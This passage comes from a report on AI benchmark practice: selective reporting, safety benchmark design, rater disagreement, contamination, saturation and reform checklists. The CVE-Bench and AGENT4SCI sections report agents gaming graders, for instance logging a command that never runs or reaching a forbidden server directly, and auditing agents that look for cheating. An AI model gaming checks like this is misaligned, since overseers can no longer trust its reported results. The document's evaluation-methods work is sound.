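Developers can also be selective about which benchmarks they mention. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied 139 model releases by 11 large developers in 2025 and found 231 benchmarks in the announcements. Of these, 63.2% were each used by just one developer, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. The most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases. If developers chose independently, two releases picked at random would both include it only about 22% of the time.

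Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench measures programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others used it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

None of the 15 most popular benchmarks is a safety benchmark. However, Baack and colleagues left out system cards, the longer technical reports in which developers usually put safety results, so their finding is about what developers advertise. A company may run many safety tests that it doesn't mention in a blog post. They also didn't see the scores that developers left out, so they can't say how often a company omitted a benchmark because its model did badly. Singh and colleagues likewise never saw the final scores of Meta's private models.

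Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 release reports from developers, including system cards. They scored the detail in each report on seven topics, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). Developers' own reporting averaged 0.72, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.62. The comparison is biased in the outsiders' favor, because a developer who ignored a topic got a 0, while the team found outside studies by searching for evaluations of that topic.

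Meta's reporting on bias scored 3 for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but never more than 1 for the four later releases. Across all developers, the average score for reporting on environmental cost fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The average for bias has declined less steadily, and in the latest quarter it was the highest since early 2023.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people at AI developers. One said that companies often run such evaluations only when they help sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies avoid looking bad by reporting nothing. Other gaps exist because nobody has a reliable way to measure some of these effects.

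Developers publish results from tests of chemical and biological risk, but often without the details needed to interpret them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found room for improvement in every report it examined. The reports' weakest areas included providing sample questions and fully describing how testers had prompted the model.

### How practitioners use the scores

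For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. All had either used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The product group included a nurse, a venture capitalist and several engineers.

All the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models. For the researchers, a higher score was often enough, and one said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. People working on products and policy usually wanted more evidence, and many built their own tests or checked the outputs by hand. One software developer said they had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark.

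Low scores influenced decisions more than high ones. A research engineer described a very bad result as a "hammer blow" that could end a project, whereas a good result only led to further testing. If buyers work this way too, an inflated leaderboard score may do the most harm to the developer ranked just below, because buyers won't try its model.

Interviewees also wanted tests closer to actual use. A PhD student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice results didn't reflect how models performed in clinics. Another student said the most valuable missing benchmarks would measure how models interact with people. These comments fit the finding that few agent evaluations include human-centred metrics, though the two studies are not fully independent because Jafari Meimandi worked on both.

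### Five developers of safety benchmarks

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four in industry and one at a university. The interviewees worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. Each interview lasted about an hour, and all took place between November 2025 and January 2026.

The interviewees often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark online, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, but still couldn't tell whether other developers had adopted it. Those in industry used red-teaming, product usage records and user feedback for their own safety evaluations, rather than published benchmarks. One suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks partly for public relations, and another worried that the scores give developers a false sense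 of safety.

Four of the five interviewees had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. Updating takes time and new data, which is hard to justify for a test that may have no users. An outdated benchmark is also less likely to attract users, which makes updating even harder to justify. The fifth interviewee updated regularly and gave every published dataset an estimated expiry date, assuming the questions would end up in models' training data.

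### When raters disagree about what is safe

The interviewees had different views of what it means when a safety benchmark's labellers disagree. Researchers measure inter-rater reliability with statistics such as the kappa Bean and colleagues calculated for their reviewers.

Two interviewees treated disagreement between labellers as a defect. One, who worked on mental health, found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, and organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring them closer to agreement. The other argued that a benchmark can't be valid unless its labels are reliable. They have a good case. If two psychiatrists disagree because one missed a sign of suicidal intent, the benchmark should record the right answer, since recording both opinions could let a dangerous reply pass.

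Others saw disagreement as a sign that people dispute what counts as safe. One said people in different parts of the world may not recognise the same stereotypes, and wanted benchmarks to cover the full range of views. If raters discuss an item until they all agree, the result may be only the most confident rater's opinion. Li and colleagues also note that safety benchmarks often exclude items on which raters disagree too much. This raises the agreement figure but removes borderline requests, which models probably handle most differently.

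Both can be right about different items, and a single agreement figure doesn't separate the two cases. For example, equal numbers of raters from two countries might answer yes or no, with pairs from the same country agreeing on 90% of items and pairs from different countries on 60%. Overall, pairs would agree about 75% of the time, giving a kappa of 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. Careless raters who all shared the same views could produce the same kappa. Comparing agreement within and between the countries would show the difference, as would asking the same people to label some items twice.

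If the raters were careless, using more raters or training them better would make the ranking of model families more accurate. But if the two countries really disagree, one model may be safer by the first country's standards and another by the second's, and averaging the labels would hide this.

### What five interviews can support

Li and colleagues found most of their interviewees through professional contacts and social media, and they acknowledge that interviewees may have wanted to appear competent. The sample is also small. Even if four randomly chosen industry developers all avoided published benchmarks, up to about half of all such developers could still be using them. The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist and of the reasons people give for them, but not of how common they are.

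Unlike the interviews, the Arena records cover millions of contests, and outsiders can check many of the numbers. But the records can't show why Meta tested 27 models or how it chose among them.

Leaderboard records show that developers put a lot of effort into public rankings, yet practitioners say in interviews that public scores rarely settle their decisions. The most likely explanation is that a high ranking attracts customers and press coverage, while companies rely more on their own tests when deciding whether to release a model.

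Those internal tests may well be better, because they can use real requests from the company's customers, change whenever the product does, and stay out of other developers' training data. But companies rarely share them, so outsiders can't check the answer keys for errors, rerun the tests or ask who labelled the data. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some of Anthropic's headline results depend on internal testing frameworks or on configurations that customers can't use, and that this is common among leading developers.

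Outsiders know even less about agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the AI agents in an index had their own system cards. Many developers instead publish safety information about the underlying language model, which doesn't cover the tools, memory and permissions they add.

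## Reform proposals and the evidence for them

Most teams that have found faults in benchmarks have also published advice on avoiding them. The advice is usually sensible, but there is little evidence that following it produces a better benchmark. The best evidence comes from a cybersecurity test that researchers measured before and after repairing it. There is also good evidence for a more modest claim, that conference rules can change what authors document.

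### Tests that don't measure what they claim to

Bean and colleagues ended their review of 445 benchmark papers with eight recommendations for benchmark authors, broken down into 27 checklist items. Authors should start using the list while designing the test, because a definition written afterwards may just describe what the test contains. Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark to satisfy every item, but they want authors to include the completed checklist in an appendix and explain each skipped item.

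*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes AGENT4SCI, a recent benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine learning methods for scientific problems. Researchers could try the recommendations on it.

| Recommendation | What authors should do | How it applies to AGENT4SCI |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise definition, state what it excludes and measure sub-skills separately | Agents can beat a published method with a new idea or with better tuning. These are different skills and need separate scores. |
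| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for unrelated skills, answer formats and errors in reading answers | A baseline that only tunes settings shows how much of a gain needs no new idea. A separate agent computes the scores with standard code. |
| Use representative tasks | Sample from a defined range and check every item | People verified the reproduced baselines. Requiring a reproducible baseline may favour unusually tidy research. |
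| Acknowledge reused data | Report the flaws of the old data and compare old and new results | Each task keeps the original benchmark's metric, including any flaws. The paper compares agents with the reproduced baselines. |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for leaks, hold some items back and check likely training data | Agents can't see the held-out test data, but the underlying model may have read about better methods in training. |
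| Use statistics | Justify the sample size and report uncertainty | The paper reports how much results vary between runs. |
| Analyse errors | Find out why models fail and whether the cause is the target skill | An auditing agent, validated against human judgement, looks for cheating in every run. Honest failures need study too. |
| Justify validity | Explain the choice of tasks and metric, and discuss limitations | The paper documents limitations and names the lack of a human-researcher baseline as the main gap. |

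AGENT4SCI does well on the second recommendation, which many agent benchmarks neglect. Contamination is harder to deal with. If an agent improves on an older method, it may have discovered the improvement or remembered it from a later paper, and hiding the test data doesn't rule out the latter. One solution would be to use only methods that were still the best published when the model's training data ended, though that would leave fewer tasks.

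Writing down a definition or a limitation takes a few hours. A human baseline is much more expensive, because someone has to pay researchers to attempt the same tasks. Bean and colleagues point out that a small, well-chosen set of questions can be more valid than a large one and cheaper to run.

They didn't test whether using their list produces better benchmarks. Their worked example is GSM8K, which already existed, and they would add held-out questions, an error analysis and a canary string (a unique marker that lets developers find and remove test material from their training data). Other researchers later sorted GSM8K errors into types and used the results to guide model improvements, which is some evidence that error analysis is worth the effort.

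The *BetterBench* checklist covers more of the practical work, such as supplying a script that reproduces the results, stating a licence and reporting the score a model would get by guessing. Reuel and colleagues stress that many items take little effort. One is displaying a build status, an automatic notice of whether the latest code passes its own tests, which only three of their 24 benchmarks did. But the 2024 paper contains only one round of scores, so it can't show whether developers improved their benchmarks after seeing the scores.

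*BenchMarker* (2026) surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control. Several had taken questions from human exams and assumed the questions were sound, but exam questions had flaws too.

Finding a flaw is also easier than fixing it. When a language model rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the BenchMarker software found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) cautions that no expert confirmed these flaws, so the true rate could be lower. Either way, a person should check automated repairs before anyone uses them.

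### Safety scores that say little about harm

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for safety benchmarks:

1. State which risks the test leaves out.
2. Look for new risks, for example through open-ended attacks and contributions from outsiders.
3. Treat known machine learning problems, such as unfamiliar data, as safety problems.
4. Call results observed rates rather than probabilities, and weight them by how common each kind of request is in real use.
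5. Base levels of severity on research, regulations or industry standards.
6. Report uncertainty, and add a safety margin when applying results to real use.
7. Define each harm and say whose values decided what counts as harmful.
8. Record the exact versions of models, prompts, judges and settings.
9. Base test scenarios on real use, or explain the limits of invented ones.
10. Keep updating the test, with help from the people it concerns.

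The first would take almost no effort, yet only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in their review (34%) do it explicitly. Yu and colleagues label each of their 37 checklist items by the effort it requires. High-effort items include tracking how common different requests are and involving the communities that a harm affects.

As a demonstration, Yu and colleagues checked *AIR-Bench 2024* against the list. It fully met seven items, partly met 15 and missed 15. Its strengths were a clear account of whose rules define harm and a comparison of its coverage with earlier tests, the broadest of which included only 71% of its risk categories. It had no confidence intervals and no conversations longer than one exchange. The audit shows that the checklist can find gaps, but Yu and colleagues didn't fill them and rerun the test, so it is unknown whether that would change which models look safest.

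The recommendations on estimating risk are the most disputed. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe, who argues that such estimates may not suit AI because failures come from interactions between software, people and institutions rather than from parts that break at a known rate. A precise number could then give false assurance. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem. Engineers in those fields use rough estimates to find the largest risks, then add safety margins for what the estimates miss.

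That is a reasonable defence of rough comparisons, but the estimates need checking. In Yu and colleagues' example, two of the four results don't match the inputs. Readers can find the error only because the paper prints every input, which is a good argument for the paper's advice to make assumptions visible.

For tests of agents, Li and colleagues, who compared twelve models on four safety benchmarks, propose a minimum reporting standard:

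- who or what threatens safety, and what the agent has the authority to do
- how realistic the test environment is
- a joint measure of safety and usefulness
- how often the agent refuses harmless tasks
- harm scores weighted by severity
- variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals
- how anyone checked the LLM judge, if there is one
- how closely the safety scores follow general capability

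Benchmark authors would have to do most of this work. Describing the environment takes a paragraph, but measuring usefulness and needless refusals requires a second set of tasks. In Li and colleagues' comparison table, 26 of 45 entries lack even basic information such as the number of tasks or tools.

The eight items wouldn't necessarily have caught the apparent problem in Li and colleagues' own study, where the scores from one prompt injection test may be reversed. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, proposes that each benchmark include a standard entry for every metric, giving its exact meaning, the kind of judge, how results are combined and any departure from the usual definition. An entry that said "higher means safer" would take a minute to write and would make such a mistake easy to spot.

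### Agent tests that can pass the wrong work

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 items for builders of agent benchmarks and is more technical than the other lists. Under the ten items on tasks, builders should name the exact versions of tools, clear away files left by earlier runs, keep agents from reaching the answers and freeze the test environment. They should also write an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible, and investigate odd results in trial runs, such as an agent failing easy tasks but passing hard ones, since it may have found a shortcut.

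Another 20 items cover grading, and which of them apply depends on the grading method. If the grader looks for a phrase in the answer, it has to handle negation and reject responses that list every possible answer. If it compares the final state of a database with the correct one, it should accept every valid result and check that the agent changed nothing else. If an LLM judge does the grading, builders need evidence that it agrees with people. The last 13 items cover reporting, such as statistical significance and comparisons with suitable baselines.

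Zhu and colleagues fixed two faults in CVE-Bench, the website-attack test. The first affected an attack in which the agent makes a database pause and learns secrets from the delay. The grader only checked a log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by writing the command somewhere it would never run. This inflated results by 32.5 percentage points. The second affected an attack in which the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server. The team became suspicious when agents passed every trial run, and found that agents could contact the server themselves. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

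This is the strongest evidence that a checklist can improve a benchmark, because the team measured scores before and after the repairs and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. But it covers only one benchmark, and the people who wrote the checklist also applied it. Experts might have found both faults without it. To show that the checklist itself helps, researchers would have to give several teams the same benchmarks, give only half the teams the checklist, and compare how many faults each half found.

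At least one other team has adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* reports how AGENT4SCI meets each part, and says that trial runs exposed shortcuts that the final design blocks. This is encouraging, though the team assessed its own work.

The checklist covers whether agents did the task, so a benchmark could pass it without measuring anything about the people who work with them. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues' four-part score is one attempt to add such measures. Two other proposals concern what authors disclose. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) recommends stating which parts of a work product the score covers. For instance, an agent might revise a long report but be graded on one short answer. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) offers a short documentation checklist that includes which users the test is meant to represent and who supplied the labels. Such disclosure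 would make the missing measures easier to notice, but someone would still have to collect them.

### Tests that wear out

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Within 14 months of opening, the tier no longer separated the best models, and Epoch AI declared it saturated.

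A private test set, whose questions stay with the organisation that runs the test, helps with contamination. It clearly works for detecting contamination, as the 1,205 private problems written to match GSM8K showed. A version that takes less work is to publish most of the questions and hold back a similar group. A model that scores 90% on the public questions and 80% on equally hard private ones has probably seen some of the public ones. Better secrecy can't prevent saturation, since a model that really can solve the problems will solve hidden ones too.

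Keeping tests private has drawbacks. Outsiders can't find errors in an answer key they can't read, and most of the errors that auditors have found were in public tests. Someone also has to run every model and be trusted to do it fairly. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions during the first test. Encrypting public test files or adding a marker called a canary string has much smaller drawbacks, but Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark authors can't force developers to respect the marker.

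Regularly renewing a benchmark's questions deals with both contamination and saturation, because new questions can't have leaked yet and can be harder. This is easiest when software can generate the questions, as in arithmetic, and expensive when experts must write them.

Replacing the questions each year makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose model A scored 70% last year and model B scores 75% on this year's questions. If A would get only 62% on the new questions, B's lead on the same test is 13 points, although the two scores differ by only 5. Measuring that lead requires rerunning A, which is impossible if its developer has withdrawn it, and A's saved answers don't help because the questions have changed. The organisers could repeat some old questions to link the two editions, but those are the most likely to have leaked.

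When a benchmark's test data is replaced, model rankings may hold up better than scores. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that models that did better on the image collection ImageNet also did better on many other datasets. The order stayed the same even on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. However, the researchers could train every model from scratch on ImageNot, which nobody outside the companies can do with Claude or GPT. Rankings on agent safety tests also already vary considerably from one test to another.

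Version numbers at least show readers when two scores aren't comparable. Reuel and colleagues recommend marking small repairs, such as removing a faulty question, as new versions of the task, and releasing larger changes as a new version of the benchmark. This takes almost no effort, and it matters even for FrontierMath, since the 97.6% comes from a revised Tier 4 and is not strictly comparable with the 5%.

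Rules for retiring benchmarks are less developed. Reuel and colleagues ask developers who stop maintaining a benchmark to say so wherever they officially publish it, but their scoring has no criteria for retirement because they were assessing benchmarks still in use. In practice, a large user can end up making the decision, as when OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. A better rule would set the conditions for retirement in advance. For example, the organisers could stop ranking models once the differences between the top scores are within the margin of error, or once most of the remaining failures come from faulty tasks.

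A saturated safety test may still be worth running, because a new model that fails it has a problem its developer should know about. The test should remain part of routine checks, without a leaderboard.

### What official bodies and industry groups offer

So far, official bodies have mostly produced advice and software. In 2026, for example, NIST issued draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. RAND, a US research organisation, has also produced a collection of best practices, which the *2025 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2025) describes as covering validity and reproducibility.

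Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission's AI Office had announced in 2025 that it would invite bids to build new evaluations and improve existing ones. These powers make the quality of the tests more important, because a company facing a fine has a strong incentive to look for errors in the tests' answer keys.

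Bean and colleagues cite Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing software, as one of the shared tools that have helped with reproducibility. Teams that use the same code avoid many accidental differences, but Inspect can't make a poor test valid. Researchers from the institute also co-wrote Zhu and colleagues' checklist.

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Yu and colleagues class it as a test of known risks that sorts answers into harmful and harmless. They also cite evidence from its developers that a single label can cover very different requests. Prompts labelled as violent wrongdoing included both practical planning and fictional role-play, and a single failure rate would combine the two.

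MLCommons working groups also helped develop BenchRisk, a list of ways that benchmarks fail and steps that make failure less likely. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* adopts 19 practices from *BetterBench*. It treats peer review as a general safeguard, on the theory that reviewers will notice problems nobody thought to list.

*Croissant* (2024) introduced a standard file format that describes a dataset so that software can read it. The format is probably the consortium's most widely used contribution to documentation. A shared format for model results is of little use if developers leave it blank, as they often did in the *Evaluation Cards* database. To make developers report more, Reuel and colleagues suggest independent publication of results, conditions in government contracts, and legislation.

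### What changed when a conference made rules

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has had a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks since 2021, and it encouraged documentation from early on. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) examined 232 of the track's papers from 2021 to 2023 and found that about 91% had attached documentation. About 65% discussed how far their data would generalise, compared with 8% of papers in journals that publish datasets. The encouragement may have helped, but machine learning researchers may also care more about generalisation than people who collect data for other purposes.

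In 2025 the conference began to require a Croissant file with each dataset. This is a useful test of whether compulsion works, because almost none of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues graded in 2024 had standardised metadata. *Croissant Baker* (2026) found a working file for 426 of the 497 papers accepted in 2025, or 85.7%. Only two of the 425 papers with a public web address for a dataset lacked a file, and the other 69 papers without one had no such address.

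The rule succeeded partly because popular hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate the basic file automatically, so many authors had little to do. Croissant also has a "Responsible AI" extension for describing biases, sensitive content and how people collected the data. Authors have to fill this in themselves, and NeurIPS reports that very few did in 2025.

For 2026, NeurIPS also asked for the responsible AI metadata fields. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) warned authors that reviewers would see a flag on submissions without them. The results should show how well a rule works when authors can't rely on software to fill in the fields, but the published figures cover only 2025.

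The 2026 NeurIPS call for papers has other changes that match the reform proposals. Authors must state what claims their dataset or evaluation supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations. Anyone submitting a benchmark suite must include the code, and organisers may reject a paper without review if its data or code is inaccessible. The call also lists user studies among welcome submissions, which might encourage more evaluations with human participants, though it doesn't require them.

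In a survey by the organisers about the 2025 rules, 63% of 851 authors rated the hosting and metadata requirements as effective in raising standards, and 70% of 155 reviewers said the compliance checklist made their work more efficient. The track had 1,995 submissions and 2,680 reviewers, so many people did not answer. Of the reviewers who did, 11% had not looked at the datasets directly.

None of this shows that the benchmarks became more accurate. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) objects that the conference's policies mainly concern descriptive metadata, and a Croissant file can perfectly describe a dataset full of wrong answers. A direct test would be to run an automated audit like Wang and colleagues' on random samples of the track's benchmarks from before and after the rules, and compare the fault rates. There is no such published comparison for NeurIPS, and the only one for any of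 the checklists is the repair of CVE-Bench.

### Objections to checklists and standards

Authors can satisfy a checklist without improving the test. In a scoring scheme from *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025), a benchmark earns one documentation point if an academic paper about it exists, whatever the paper's quality. Many safety benchmarks similarly include a disclaimer about uncertainty but no estimate of it. As Reuel and colleagues argue, even the easy items are better than nothing, as long as readers don't take a completed list as proof of quality. Items that outsiders can check, such as whether the code runs or whether an agent that does nothing fails, are harder to fake than a statement that the authors considered validity.

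Standards might also keep bad measures in use. Li and colleagues want researchers to agree on eight to ten benchmarks that everyone would run, which would make models much easier to compare. But a fault in one of those benchmarks would then affect every comparison, and companies that had trained their models to do well on it would resist changing it. Standard reporting carries less risk than standard tests, because a team that reports its error bars and settings can still choose any metric. If researchers do agree on a common set, they should also agree on how to remove a benchmark from it.

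The cost to small teams is the hardest objection to answer. Reuel and colleagues warn that requiring experts could shut out researchers with less money and fewer connections, and Yu and colleagues fear that their own recommendations could widen existing inequalities. Some costs are falling, because hosting sites generate metadata and automated audits are fairly cheap. But automation doesn't remove the expense of recruiting psychiatrists or paying scientists to provide a human baseline. Conferences could require the cheap reforms for every benchmark and the expensive ones only for benchmarks that companies or regulators rely on, with those companies and regulators paying for the work.
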